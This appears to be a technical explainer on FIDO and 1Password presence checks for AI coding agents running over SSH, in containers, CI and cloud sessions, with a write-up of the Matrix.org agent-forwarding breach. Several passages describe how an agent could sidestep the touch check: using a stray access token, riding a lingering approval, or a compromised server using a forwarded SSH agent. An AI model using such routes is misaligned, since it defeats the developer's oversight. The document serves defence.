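# Human presence checks on credentials when AI agents run remotely, in containers or unattended

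## What a local presence check does

A presence check is a physical act, such as a touch or a fingerprint, that a device requires before it uses a credential. Developers rely on it to protect the keys they use to log in to servers, publish code and sign their work. Malware on a laptop can start a login, but it cannot perform the physical act. The check assumes that somebody is at the machine. This is less and less true now that developers give work to AI agents, which are programs driven by a language model that run commands and call services. An agent can work for hours, often on another machine, while its owner is elsewhere.

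A local presence check still works in the simplest case, where the AI agent runs on the developer's laptop. The agent finishes a change and runs `git push`, the command that sends new commits (saved changes to the code) to a server such as GitHub. A security key in the USB port blinks, and the push goes through once the developer touches it. According to GitHub's *Security keys are now supported for SSH Git operations*, every push, fetch and pull needs its own tap, while local operations such as merging or switching branches need none. The agent can therefore edit and test without interruption, and the developer needs to touch the key only when the agent sends work to the server or gets new work from it.

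### From the command to the signature

Git does not handle the login itself. It starts `ssh`, the client program for Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for encrypted connections to other machines. To log in, `ssh` needs a signature made with the developer's private key, and it gets one from the SSH agent, a small local program that holds SSH keys, or handles to them, and signs on request. In this case the SSH agent has only a handle. The key belongs to an authenticator, the hardware that holds a key and performs the presence check. An authenticator can be a separate security key or a chip inside the laptop; this one follows FIDO, a family of open standards for such devices. The request then runs as follows:

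1. `ssh` connects to the server and the two negotiate encryption, which leaves both with an identifier unique to this session.
2. `ssh` builds the message to sign. It contains the session identifier, the account name and the public key.
3. `ssh` finds the SSH agent through an environment variable, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, and sends it a signing request. Miller, in *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the internet standard for this exchange, gives the request three fields: the key to use, the data to sign and some flags.
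4. The SSH agent passes the handle and a hash of the message (a 32-byte digest) to the authenticator.
5. The authenticator blinks. When somebody touches it, it signs and returns the signature.
6. The signature travels back through the SSH agent and `ssh` to the server, which checks it against the public key that the developer registered earlier and accepts the login.
7. Only now does Git tell the server which repository it wants, and send the commits.

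If nobody touches the key, the SSH agent returns a failure message with no details and the push fails. There is also little time to find the developer, because by default the OpenSSH server drops a connection that has not logged in within 120 seconds, according to *sshd_config*, OpenBSD's manual for the server's settings.

### How the signature records the touch

An authenticator can attest to user presence, meaning that someone touched it, and to user verification, meaning that the person also passed a PIN or biometric check. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard for using these devices on websites, treats the presence test as a yes-or-no result and describes verification as a way to tell individual users apart. On a device with a fingerprint reader, one gesture completes both checks.

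Neither user presence nor user verification identifies a particular person. *User Presence vs User Verification*, by the security-key maker Yubico, points out that a touch without verification could come from anyone physically at the device. Verification narrows this to people who know the PIN or have enrolled a finger, and W3C's text allows for several such people on the same device.

For SSH, the record of all this is a single byte. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, specifies that the authenticator signs the following data:

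`SHA256(application) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ SHA256(message)`

The application is a label, normally `ssh:`. The counter increases with each signature, so a server can detect two copies of a key in use. The flags byte has one bit for user presence and another for user verification. The format allows extensions, but SSH defines none, so the signed data is 69 bytes long. The server receives the flags and counter with the signature, rebuilds the 69 bytes and checks the signature against them. Malware on the laptop cannot turn on the presence bit after signing, because any change to the flags byte invalidates the signature.

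An OpenSSH server requires user presence for FIDO keys by default, but the entry for a particular key can waive this requirement. The `touch-required` setting overrides that waiver, and `verify-required` makes the server refuse any FIDO signature without the user verification bit.

This only works if the server reads the byte. The FIDO protocol lets a program ask for a signature without a touch, in which case the authenticator leaves the presence bit clear and the server is supposed to refuse the login. Until 2026, servers built on the *ssh* package in the Go programming language's cryptography library did not check the bit. Valsorda's *OpenSSH 8.2 Just Works with U2F/FIDO2 Security Keys* dates the package's support for these keys to December 2019, so the flaw lasted more than six years. OSV's *CVE-2026-39831* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates it 9.1 out of 10. The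 flaw is useful only to someone who can already send requests to the victim's security key, but that is the attacker the touch is meant to stop.

A developer creating a key can ask for user verification with a PIN. Ribisch objected in *verify-required*, a message to an OpenSSH mailing list, that this choice does not bind the server. Weisgerber (2025) replied in *verify-required* that the key-generation program also asks the authenticator to protect the new credential, so the device itself can refuse to sign without the PIN. Both are right, because the developer's choice protects that one key, but an administrator who wants the same guarantee for every FIDO key still has to set it on the server.

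Ordinary SSH keys have no flags byte, so the two server settings have no effect on them. Some SSH agents keep an ordinary key in a laptop's secure chip and ask for a fingerprint before each signature, but the server receives a normal signature that doesn't show whether anyone was present. The same is true of the confirmation option in Miller's standard, which lets an SSH agent show a dialog before it signs. That check is only as reliable as the laptop's own software, and a program that can control the screen may be able to approve the request itself.

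### Why nobody can copy the key

A FIDO key leaves a file on disk that looks like a private key but holds the handle instead. According to OpenSSH, many authenticators recompute the private key from the handle and a secret unique to the device. Valsorda presumes that most encrypt the private key under such a secret and give the computer the encrypted key to store. Either way, a thief who copies the file can't use it without the hardware. Under W3C's standard, the private key is expected to stay hidden even from the authenticator's owner.

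By contrast, anyone who gets an ordinary SSH key file can impersonate its owner, and a thief can guess at the passphrase offline for as long as he likes, according to Alvarez and Hills (2026) in *OpenSSH + FIDO workshop*, training slides from Yubico.

A bearer credential is even more exposed, because it is a token or password that works for whoever holds it, such as a GitHub personal access token or a cloud service's API key. The program that uses it must hold the secret and send it with its requests, so the secret tends to end up in environment variables, configuration files and logs. An AI agent that can read those places can use the token, and if the agent leaks it, anyone who receives it can use it from any machine until it expires or its owner revokes it. With a FIDO key, by contrast, an agent gets only one signature per touch, and that signature is good for one session.

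A developer can easily undo this advantage by accident. GitHub accepts access tokens as well as SSH keys, so an AI agent that finds a token on the laptop can push with it without anyone touching the security key. GitHub suggests removing older SSH keys from an account once a hardware-backed one is in place, and the same reasoning applies to tokens with write access.

### What a touch leaves open

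A touch is solid evidence that someone is at the device at that moment, because Yubico's touch sensors do not respond to software. It gives very little indication of what that person meant to allow.

Valsorda notes that the signed message belongs to the SSH session. It contains nothing about the repository, the branch or the commits, because Git sends those after the login. On GitHub, the account name doesn't distinguish requests either, since everybody logs in as `git`. A harmless fetch and a forced push that overwrites the main branch therefore produce the same kind of signing request. Even an authenticator with a screen could not show the difference, because it receives only a hash.

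One touch can also cover more than one command. SSH clients can run several sessions over a single connection, a feature called multiplexing, and an OpenSSH server allows ten open sessions per connection by default. A developer who has turned on multiplexing needs one touch per connection instead of one per operation.

The person usually has little to read. When `ssh` uses the key directly, it prints a line that names the key and asks the user to confirm presence. Once the key is in the SSH agent, even that line may not appear, because the SSH agent has no access to the terminal. According to *Easily Using SSH with FIDO2/U2F Hardware Security Keys*, a setup guide, "you just have to know to touch" unless a separate program opens a window. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt. By that standard, touching a blinking key is weak consent. It is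 weaker when an AI agent chose the command, because a developer who is reading email while the AI agent works has to infer why the key is blinking, whereas one who typed `git push` already knows.

That gap matters because an SSH key often gives broad access. According to the personal blog post *Hot Keys and Hardware Keys for Agentic Workflows*, an AI agent with one unlocked SSH key can push a typo fix, force-push to the main branch, change production secrets, or log in to servers as root. A touch requirement doesn't change what the key allows, but it makes each login wait for a person, so the agent can't do any of these things at night or a hundred times in a minute. It will not stop a bad push when the developer expects a good one. Tech Times also distinguishes a touch at login from consent to a specific action.

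Signed commits come closer to approval of particular content. Git can sign each commit with the same FIDO key, and the signature covers the commit itself, so nobody can move it to different code. Yubico's *Secure Your Code Integrity* presents this as evidence that someone with the key and its PIN was present. That person still depends on the laptop to show what the commit contains. Rebasing, which rewrites a series of commits, also means signing every one of them again. *Laptops all have built-in security tokens these days* (2026) describes giving up a fingerprint-reading security key for this reason. If an AI agent tidied up a branch of twenty commits, someone would have to touch the key twenty times, then once more for the push, and probably wouldn't inspect the twentieth commit before signing it.

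### Checks on use and checks on unlocking

A fingerprint prompt may guard either the use of a key or the place where a secret is stored, and the two can look identical on screen. The key never leaves a touch-protected FIDO authenticator, so every signature requires another touch. With a token in a password manager, the fingerprint unlocks the store and the program receives the token, which it can then use repeatedly or pass on without another check.

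*Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* (2026) describes a shell that its author had set up to fetch tokens from the password manager 1Password whenever it started. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, opens a new shell for each command, so each command brought up a fingerprint prompt. Each fingerprint released the tokens into a shell where the command could do anything with them, and the prompt didn't show what that would be. The user was therefore not approving each use of the tokens, though it felt that way. The author ended the prompts by writing the tokens to plain files, which left bearer credentials on the disk. The AI agent could already get at the tokens, so the main harm is that any other program running under the same account can now read them too, at any time.

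Some SSH agents, including 1Password's, fall between the two. 1Password's agent returns signatures without releasing the private key. Its prompt names the application and the key. By default, one approval lets that application use the key until 1Password locks or quits, though the user can instead choose a fixed period of up to 24 hours. An AI agent running in an approved terminal can sign throughout that time without anybody noticing. Locking 1Password ends this access, but it would not stop an AI agent from using a token it had already received. A stricter setting requires approval for every request. Even then, the prompt may not appear immediately, because 1Password holds back requests from background windows, where many people leave AI agents running, and shows a dot on its icon instead.

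So far the AI agent, the authenticator and the developer have all been in one place. Developers also run AI agents on remote machines that they reach over SSH. Some use agent forwarding, which relays signing requests back to the SSH agent on their own computer. Others use a development container, which has its own files and tools for building and testing a project in isolation from the rest of the machine. A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that starts automatically to build and test each change, usually with nobody logged in. In a cloud session, the AI agent works on a provider's computer, and the developer may start it from a phone and then put the phone away.

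## Why the prompt fails over SSH, in containers, in CI and in the cloud

A presence check needs four things. The program requesting the credential must be able to reach the authenticator. The prompt must be displayed somehow, whether as a window, a line in the terminal or just the light on a security key. A person must be there when it appears, and must have enough information to tell which request caused it.

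A developer sitting at the laptop where the AI agent runs has all of these except good information. The other setups lack more. The command usually fails with an error if the path is missing, and tends to hang until something times out if the display or the person is missing. In both cases the work stops, but the credential stays locked. Missing information is worse for security, because the developer can still touch the key and approve a request that nobody understood.

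### SSH: the prompt opens on the wrong machine, or nowhere

*SSH agent terminal password prompt?* (2022), a question on 1Password's user forum, describes a developer who used 1Password's SSH agent on a desktop PC without trouble. Away from the office, the developer logged in to the PC from a laptop and ran `git push`. The request reached the SSH agent, but 1Password asked for a password in a window on the PC's own monitor, where nobody could see it. An AI agent that a developer starts on an office machine over SSH will run into the same problem.

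A 1Password employee recommended agent forwarding, so that the laptop's SSH agent would handle the request and show the prompt on the laptop. The user first had to change the PC's settings, because the PC kept using its own SSH agent even in remote sessions.

With a FIDO security key, there may be no prompt window. In *Confirm user presence via ssh-agent protocol?*, a message to the OpenSSH developers' mailing list, Hathaway (2025) reported switching to a key that needs a touch for every operation. The terminal did not indicate that a touch was needed, and the connection "appears to simply hang". Hathaway asked for a new SSH agent protocol message so that the reminder could appear in the terminal.

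Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, replied the next day that the SSH agent can already use `SSH_ASKPASS` to signal that it needs a touch or a PIN (Miller, 2025). This environment variable names a small program that opens a window when OpenSSH needs something from the user. A terminal message, however, would be hard to fit into the SSH agent, the FIDO layer or the protocol.

Under Miller's standard for the SSH agent protocol, an SSH agent sends messages only in reply to requests, and it answers a signing request with either a signature or a failure. It cannot send a "touch the key now" message in between. `ssh` also cannot reliably tell beforehand whether a touch will be necessary, because the SSH agent's list of keys contains only each public key and a comment. The standard allows extensions, so developers could design a new exchange for this, but both the SSH agent and the program calling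 it would have to support it.

Miller had explained the FIDO side three months earlier, in reply to a bug report by visco (2025), *"Confirm user presence for key" shown twice when using a security key*. The first reminder appeared when the key was not waiting for a touch. According to Miller, OpenSSH cannot determine whether a FIDO operation will succeed without trying it, and most of these operations block until the device responds, so OpenSSH prints the reminder first. In visco's case, the device had probably rejected the first attempt immediately because it required a PIN, so OpenSSH asked for the PIN and printed the reminder again. A new protocol message would produce the same false alarms unless OpenSSH solved this problem too.

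The `SSH_ASKPASS` window works in some setups. Tim (2023), in *ssh-agent hides sk "confirm user presence" message*, noticed while forwarding a key that the reminder to touch it was missing. In debug mode, Tim's SSH agent printed the reminder in its own output, which is normally hidden. After Tim installed an askpass program, the SSH agent found it and opened a window that closes when somebody touches the key.

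That window opens on the machine where the SSH agent runs. This works for a developer who forwards requests to a laptop, but not when the agent runs on a remote server with no graphical desktop. Miller (2020), in *OpenSSH not requesting touch on FIDO keys*, listed other reasons why the window may not appear. The desktop may have quietly started its own SSH agent, the askpass program may not be where OpenSSH looks for it, or the SSH agent may have started without `DISPLAY`, the variable that specifies which screen programs should use.

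*FIDO2 user verification impossible when using the ssh agent*, a bug report from an Ubuntu user, describes a login failure with a key that requires a PIN. When the key was in the SSH agent, the login failed immediately and the security key never lit up. The same key worked when `ssh` used it directly and could ask for the PIN in the terminal. A missing askpass program may have been the cause, but an AI agent's owner would see only a refused login.

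Schermer (2025), another participant in Hathaway's thread, would rely on the key's blinking as the reminder, since regular users learn to notice it. This is reasonable for people who type their own commands with the key in view. An AI agent on a remote machine has only a command that produces no output. It may mistake this for a network fault and retry, making the key blink again for no reason the key's owner can see. A line of text would help the agent more than it would have helped Hathaway, because the agent could pass it on to the owner.

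Schermer also suggested creating a FIDO key that needs no touch and letting the SSH agent ask for confirmation instead. That moves the check from hardware into software, and the server's administrator would have to waive the touch requirement for that key.

OpenSSH (2026) lists no touch message among the changes in version 10.5, released in August. When `ssh` has several certificates to choose from (public keys signed by an authority that the server trusts), it now starts with those whose FIDO keys need no touch, which makes prompts rarer. If an AI agent has access to both kinds and the server accepts one that needs no touch, the agent's owner will never see a prompt.

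### Development containers: the screen is there but the path may not be

A development container often runs on the developer's own computer, so the screen and the person are both there. The difficulty is getting the request out of the container, and how hard that is depends on which program makes the request.

In *1Password CLI Biometric Authentication in Dev Container* (2024), another forum thread, a developer on a MacBook used `op`, 1Password's command-line tool, to load secrets into a project. The tool worked on the Mac but could not connect from inside a container, although 1Password's fingerprint prompt for SSH keys still worked from that container.

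The SSH agent listens on a socket, which looks like a file, and an editor such as VS Code can relay that socket into the container. The `op` tool talks to 1Password's desktop app, which checks what is calling it. According to 1Password, the connection on a Mac runs through XPC, Apple's system for messages between programs on one machine, and both programs' code signatures are checked. On Windows, the app verifies the signature of the program connecting through a named pipe, the Windows counterpart of a socket. On Linux, it accepts connections only from processes in a particular user group.

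The Linux check is the easiest to satisfy from a container, but it still isn't easy. In *My painful journey of group permissions to make native 1Password work*, a blog post from October 2025, the author shared 1Password's socket and settings with the container. The connection reached the desktop app, which rejected it because the caller was not in the right group. After four hours of troubleshooting, the author got `op` to run under the expected group number, and the prompt appeared on the host.

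The same post calls the original barrier deliberate, because a sandbox should not be able to reach its owner's passwords by default. The author accepts that a malicious program in the container could now call `op`, but argues that this is no worse than running the program outside a container, because 1Password still requires confirmation in the desktop app. That is true for the first request, but once the developer approves it, the authorization extends to other processes started from the same terminal session. A program that gets into that session therefore needs no further confirmation.

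1Password's users have been asking for a supported way to use its `op` CLI in dev containers since 2024. A 1Password employee replied to *First-Class Support for Dev Containers and 'op' CLI* (2024) a year later, passing it on as a feature request and suggesting service accounts in the meantime. A service account gives `op` a token through an environment variable, which removes the prompt. Sylvain (2026), in *Link the 1Password CLI in a container to the 1Password application*, rejected this because other programs in the container, such as VS Code, might pick up the token. In April 2026 a user in the original thread still knew of no straightforward solution. Releasebot's *Developers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of 1Password's announcements up to December 3, lists no container support, so there is probably still no supported way to do this.

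*bridge op CLI for devcontainer / remote use* (theoephraim, 2026) proposes a small program that runs on the host, receives requests from the container and runs `op` on its behalf. The fingerprint prompt then works, but it names the bridge as the program asking for access, whichever program made the request. One approval also covers every later caller that has the bridge's token, until 1Password's session ends.

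1Password's normal prompt for `op` shows only the account and the process that the user is authorizing, such as the terminal application. In *more context for CLI clients*, a user with several background programs complained of having to approve whatever was calling `op`, which could be a malicious script. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* describes a tool that its author wrote for this reason, with a prompt that shows the exact command, the working directory and the secrets that the AI agent requests. 1Password has a similar prompt for Anthropic's Claude, which lists the requested access and lets the user change or refuse it. Both prompts are clear improvements, but they open on the Mac where the secrets are, so the developer still has to be at that machine.

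### Sharing the SSH agent's socket

The SSH route into a container is better established, but it breaks easily. In *SSH forwarding doesn’t work with dev containers*, a June 2026 report about the AI code editor Cursor, the socket existed inside the container and answered requests, but the SSH agent behind it listed no keys. Cursor's staff called this a known bug with no date for a fix, and suggested sharing the host's socket with the container directly. They warned that this might fail with 1Password and would not work on Windows. The reporter later got everything working after finding that he had skipped part of the setup, so his case is weak evidence for the bug, although the staff's reply suggests that other users have it.

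According to the forum thread *SSH Agent Forwarding broken*, Google's editor Antigravity set `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` inside the container but never created the socket file it pointed to. The same container worked in VS Code on the same computer, so the fault is probably in Antigravity. The thread has no reply and no fix.

In a thread started by bjoernb (2025), another user wrote that VS Code's socket sharing had worked for about three years and then stopped, around the time of an update to the editor's container extension. Windows adds another obstacle because Linux containers can't see Windows named pipes. *Use 1Password in Windows with WSL2 Dev Containers* gets around this with two small relay programs, so a commit made in the container brings up the Windows fingerprint or face prompt.

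A command can hang without a prompt for reasons unrelated to the presence check. One user in *Visual Studio Code remote development server and 1Password ssh config* had shared the socket successfully, but `git clone` hung in the container, whereas on the host it would have asked for a fingerprint. Switching off the fingerprint option made no difference. The container lacked the user's SSH configuration, so a server nickname that worked on the host didn't work there. An AI agent has even less information when a command hangs, because it can't see whether a prompt is open on the host's screen.

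### CI runners and cloud sessions: a new machine with nobody at it

A hosted CI runner is usually a new virtual machine that the provider starts for one job and deletes afterwards. It has no USB port the developer can reach, no enrolled fingerprint and no screen that anyone is watching. Copying the developer's FIDO key file to the runner doesn't help, because the file works only with the developer's security key, so neither the runner nor a thief can use a copy on its own.

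A team could run its own CI machine in the office and plug a security key into it. Jobs could then reach the key, and its blinking light would show that it needed a touch. But jobs start whenever a person or an AI agent pushes a change, so whoever sits nearest would have to touch the key for work they may never have seen. They would soon learn to do it without asking what the job was.

Unlike a CI job, a cloud session often has a person who started it and may be reading its messages, but that person isn't where the prompt appears. In *Can we get a gh auth login style flow for the CLI?*, a request to 1Password from about April 2026, prescod describes AI agents in remote environments and in containers without a screen, where `op` hangs waiting for a password or fingerprint that nobody can give it. prescod did not want to give an autonomous AI agent a long-lived token instead, and asked for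 a login that a person could complete elsewhere.

In *Remote approval for op CLI / desktop prompts to support Agentic Workflows*, Gregory describes a similar problem that didn't involve a cloud provider. A new Claude Code feature let Gregory direct the AI agent from anywhere by phone, but 1Password's prompts still opened on the desktop. Gregory could have approved them on the phone, which has a screen and a fingerprint reader, but 1Password had no way to send them there. Cloud services usually avoid this problem for repository access by giving the session its own credential.

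### Requests at 3 a.m.

Even with all of these technical problems solved, the check still fails if the key's owner is asleep. Suppose an AI agent works overnight on a laptop with a security key in its USB port. At 3 a.m. it runs `git push` and the key blinks. Nobody is there to touch it, so the login times out. The agent can retry, but each attempt will time out until someone returns in the morning, and any work that depends on the push has to wait. A developer who returns at eight and finds the key blinking can't easily tell whether the request is from the original push, a retry or something new.

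A longer timeout would keep the first request open, but it would also give the developer more time to forget the task's details before answering. It would not help a CI job if the provider deletes the job's machine before the developer answers.

Many tools handle a user's absence by keeping an earlier approval valid. 1Password's authorization for `op` expires after ten minutes without use, and after 12 hours in any case. If a developer approves at 6 p.m. and leaves the app unlocked, an AI agent that calls `op` at least every ten minutes can keep fetching secrets until 6 a.m. If it stops to run a fifteen-minute test suite, the authorization lapses and the next call opens a prompt that nobody is there to answer. A 3 a.m. request therefore succeeds only if the agent has called `op` often enough, and even then the developer's presence was last checked at 6 p.m.

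AI agents also tend to lose such approvals by accident, because 1Password ties each one to a terminal session. Nous Research warns in the manual for its AI agent, Hermes, that commands can lose their authorization from one call to the next, and recommends running them all inside one long-lived terminal session. In a September beta, 1Password (2026) changed its tool so that repeated commands from an AI agent on a Mac share one authorization instead of prompting each time. This interrupts the developer much less, but one fingerprint now covers more requests, including some that the agent had not yet planned when the developer approved access.

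The table compares the four default setups, without forwarding, a bridge or a stored token. The entries apply while the developer is awake. Overnight, the entry for a person would be "no" in every row.

| Setup | Path to the authenticator | Display for the prompt | Person there | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote machine over SSH | Only if the authenticator is attached to that machine | On the remote machine's own screen, if it has one | At the laptop, away from the prompt | Poor: the terminal may show only a hang |
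| Development container on the developer's computer | Often works for SSH keys; blocked for 1Password's `op` | Yes, on the host | Yes | Poor: the prompt rarely shows what the request is for |
| Hosted CI runner | No | No | No | None, because no prompt reaches anyone |
| Cloud session | No | No; the owner's phone shows messages but not the prompt | Sometimes, on another device | Task messages at most |

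## Forwarding the request to a key the developer holds

When an AI agent runs on a server, the credential prompt opens on the server or not at all, but the developer is at a laptop with a working authenticator. Agent forwarding sends the request to the laptop, where the developer uses the same key and touches the same device as before. GitHub receives a normal login, and nobody has to issue a new credential or store a secret on the remote machine.

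### How a request travels back to the laptop

Suppose a developer connects to a server with `ssh -A`, which turns on agent forwarding for that connection, and starts an AI agent there. An hour later the AI agent runs `git push`. Under Miller's *RFC 9987*, the SSH agent standard cited earlier, the request gets back to the laptop like this:

1. When the developer connects, the laptop's `ssh` requests agent forwarding before any shell or command starts on the server.
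2. The server creates a socket that belongs to the developer's account there, and puts its path in `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`.
3. `git push` starts a second `ssh`, this time on the server. It finds the socket through `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and sends its signing request there, as it would to a local SSH agent.
4. The server opens a new channel inside the existing encrypted connection, and the laptop's `ssh` connects that channel to the laptop's SSH agent.
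5. The SSH agent passes the request to the authenticator, which blinks until somebody touches it.
6. The signature returns by the same route, and the `ssh` on the server uses it to log in to GitHub.

Only public keys, their comments, the data to sign and the signatures cross the network. The protocol has no request for exporting a private key. Software on the server can't fake the touch, because the authenticator is on the developer's desk.

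Git needs no changes for this, because programs use a forwarded SSH agent the same way they use a local one. According to Miller (2022), in *SSH agent restriction*, this similarity also caused a problem on the agent's side, because until that year the agent could not determine whether a request came from the laptop itself or from a server several connections away.

### Approving commits away from the desk

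Agent forwarding was designed for people who log in, type some commands and log out. An AI agent that runs for hours doesn't fit that pattern. In July 2026, one developer worked out how to use forwarding with such an agent.

One developer runs Claude Code on a MacBook Pro at home while he works from a coffee shop on a cheaper MacBook or an iPad. He signs every commit with a key in the home Mac's Secure Enclave, a chip that never releases the key. An SSH agent called Secretive requests the signatures, and the Mac requires a fingerprint or an approval from his Apple Watch. When he is out, the prompt opens on the sleeping laptop at home. Screen sharing can display it on the iPad, but he can't touch the fingerprint sensor from there.

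Agent forwarding sends the request to the device he is carrying, which has its own key. He found three gaps, though:

- **The socket is temporary.** The server creates it at a random path for each connection and deletes it when the connection closes. Programs outside that connection don't know the path.
- **Running programs keep their old settings.** Claude Code started before he connected, so it still has the `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` value from that morning. So do the shells he sees through screen sharing.
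- **Git has to name a key.** A signing request specifies a public key, and the right one depends on which device he has with him. A key written into Git's configuration is wrong whenever he moves.

To close the gaps involving the socket, he gave every program on the Mac one permanent path, `~/.ssh/agent.sock`. This is a symlink, a file that points to another file. While he is connected, it points to the forwarded socket. When he disconnects, a script points it back to Secretive. Claude Code can use the same path all day because only the symlink's target changes. The script runs whenever a shell is about to show a new prompt, so it detects that the forwarded socket is gone even in a shell that was open before he connected.

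To close the remaining gap, he left Git's `user.signingkey` setting empty, so Git runs the command in `gpg.ssh.defaultKeyCommand` before each signature. His command checks where the symlink points. If it points to a forwarded SSH agent, the command returns that agent's first key; otherwise it returns the Mac's own key. An earlier version saved the answer in a file, but background programs sometimes read the file before it was updated, and their signatures failed or used the wrong key.

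He registered every device's public key with GitHub, so a commit counts as verified whichever device signed it. He approves with Face ID on the iPad. The cheaper MacBook has no fingerprint reader, so there he approves with a double-click on his watch.

The setup then failed for some requests, which opened a prompt at home and hung instead of reaching the device the developer was holding. He had typed the command to connect to the Mac in a terminal already on the Mac, so the Mac connected to itself and forwarded its own SSH agent back to itself. The script treated this as a remote device, and signing requests went through the forwarded socket to Secretive on the same machine. He now disables forwarding when the destination is the machine he is already on. The script also compares the offered keys with the Mac's own and treats an exact match as a loop.

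Another weak point is that the symlink can lead to only one device. If he connected from the laptop and the iPad at the same time, the prompt would appear on whichever one had most recently shown a new command line. A person typing commands would notice quickly, but an AI agent would just wait.

Still, the setup works as intended, because the developer gets a prompt wherever he is connected and no private key ever exists as a file. It suits commits better than pushes, because signing a commit involves no server and so has no two-minute login limit. He can finish a conversation before he checks the prompt on his watch. The protection depends on him requiring authentication when he creates the key in Secretive, since that can't be changed later. It also depends on him rarely using the option to keep an approval active for a while, which leaves the same gap as it does in 1Password.

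### Keys that need a PIN

A FIDO key that requires only a touch usually works over agent forwarding without further setup, because a touch needs no dialog. If the key requires a PIN, the developer needs somewhere to type it, and the SSH agent can't prompt for it in the AI agent's terminal because that terminal is on a different machine.

In a March 2026 version of the OpenBSD source code, from Tangled's public copy *jcs's openbsd hax*, the SSH agent first tries to sign without a PIN. If the authenticator refuses because the PIN is missing, the agent opens a dialog through an askpass program, the kind of helper described in the previous section, and tries once more. If there is no such program, it returns a failure.

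orsissimo, in *SSH Agent Forwarding with FIDO2 Keys*, spent days on this problem. The remote machine reported only `agent refused operation`, which looks like a fault in forwarding. The solution on a Mac was to install `ssh-askpass` and add two settings:

```
export SSH_ASKPASS=ssh-askpass
export SSH_ASKPASS_REQUIRE=force
```

The PIN dialog then opened on the Mac, next to the security key, and the PIN never crossed the network. The SSH agent has to start with these settings, because typing them into a shell later has no effect on one that is already running.

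The Ubuntu bug report from the previous section fits this explanation. The reporter found that touch-only keys worked through the SSH agent. Someone else could not reproduce the failure, but used a security key with a fingerprint reader. That device may have verified the user by fingerprint, so the SSH agent would not have needed a dialog.

orsissimo also uses the method for CI environments. That can only work while somebody is connected to the CI machine and ready to type, so it suits a job that a person starts and watches.

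A PIN doesn't help the developer decide whether to approve a request, because the dialog shows only the key's type and its fingerprint (a short code that identifies the key). Developers who want the PIN should also check that it is still required after they move to a new computer. Some FIDO keys are stored entirely on the device, so a new laptop can load them from it. OpenSSH has kept the PIN or biometric requirement when loading such a key only since version 10.6, released in October (OpenSSH, 2026).

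### Other ways to reach the authenticator

Agent forwarding carries SSH signatures. When an AI agent operates a browser on a remote machine, a website may instead ask for a security key through WebAuthn, the W3C standard from the first section.

Matthew Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, showed in 2022 that a forwarded SSH agent can carry these requests too. OpenSSH talks to security keys through the same software library that a browser would use. He therefore wrote a program for the remote machine that works in four steps:

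1. It takes the website's name and its key handle from the login request, and adds them to the developer's SSH agent as though they were an SSH key.
2. The SSH agent also expects a public key, which the program doesn't have. It generates an unrelated one, since OpenSSH checks only that the public key is valid and not that it matches.
3. It asks the SSH agent to sign the website's challenge. The security key on the developer's desk blinks, and the developer touches it.
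4. It repackages the signature in the format that the website expects.

By default, OpenSSH's agent refuses to use a FIDO key that belongs to a website unless the data looks like an SSH login or another SSH signature, according to the `ssh-agent` manual in FreeBSD. To lift this restriction, the developer has to start the agent with the option `no-restrict-websafe`, which lifts it for every request. Garrett considers the restriction reasonable. Without it, someone who controls the remote machine can request a login to any website where the developer uses that security key, hoping the developer touches the key. He accepted that risk for himself. His post demonstrates the method but ends before he had connected it to a browser, so a team would have to build the rest.

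Forwarding signing requests to a phone or tablet has become easier. These devices can produce WebAuthn signatures, and some apps use them for SSH. Cabanero (2022), in *Webauthn signatures working in the wild, and client-agent support*, reported that this worked in Blink, a terminal app, except over agent forwarding, because the `ssh` program on the remote machine expected a different signature format. OpenSSH's *release 10.3* (2026) completed its support for the WebAuthn format and accepts it by default. A developer with up-to-date software on both machines should therefore have more choice about which device to carry.

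USB/IP instead sends a USB device's traffic over the network, so that a security key on the desk appears to be plugged into the server. Any program on the server that supports security keys can then use it, including browsers and `ssh`. Garrett objects that the developer can no longer use the key locally. USB/IP also weakens security because there is no SSH agent between the server and the key, so the server can send the key any command it accepts. If the key has a PIN, the developer types it on the server.

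Remote desktop software can forward the WebAuthn request alone. In Amazon DCV, for example, a browser extension on the remote machine intercepts the request and sends it to the developer's computer, as described in Amazon Web Services' *Configuring WebAuthn Redirection*. The developer answers with a security key or with Windows Hello, the fingerprint and face login in Windows. The remote machine needs no driver for the security key, and an administrator can turn the feature off. The feature works only in Chrome and Edge, so it doesn't help with `git push`, and it can't log the developer in to the remote desktop itself.

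| Method | What crosses the network | What it works for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forwarding | Public keys, data to sign, signatures | SSH logins and signed commits | The remote machine can request signatures from any key on offer |
| WebAuthn through an SSH agent | Website name, key handle, challenge, signature | Website logins, with custom software | The developer must turn off a safety check |
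| USB/IP | All traffic to and from the security key | Anything that supports the device | The key is unavailable locally, and the server controls it directly |
| WebAuthn redirection | The browser's request and the reply | Website logins in a remote desktop | Supported browsers only; no help on the command line |

Agent forwarding is the obvious choice for an AI agent that works on code, and it exposes less than USB/IP. Redirection is better for an AI agent that logs in to a website in a remote desktop while its owner watches.

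### What a compromised server can do

All four methods keep the private key off the remote machine, but none prevents that machine from requesting a signature. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* (2019) quotes the OpenSSH manual's warning that anyone who can bypass file permissions on the server can use the forwarded SSH agent. That includes any administrator or attacker with root access.

A breach at Matrix.org, which runs the largest server on the Matrix chat network, shows how this works. On 13 March 2019 an attacker broke in through a known flaw in Jenkins, a program for running CI jobs. The attacker went on to take over a build machine and left a small program there that waited for somebody to log in. On 4 April a team member logged in for maintenance with agent forwarding on. The program immediately used the forwarded SSH agent to log in to other servers as root and install the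 attacker's key, which investigators later found on 19 machines. On 5 April the attacker got into two more machines through another developer's SSH agent.

The attacker never copied the developers' private keys and didn't need to. Once the new key was in place, the attacker no longer needed anyone to be connected. The team had to rebuild its production systems and log out every user. The attacker also opened a series of GitHub issues about the flaws. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* quotes one in which the attacker blamed agent forwarding for turning a partial compromise into a complete one.

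The usual advice, also given in Miller's standard, is to forward only to servers you trust. Matrix.org's developers thought they were following it. Several had turned on forwarding for every machine under their own domain because they assumed their own servers were trustworthy, but the build machine had been compromised three weeks earlier.

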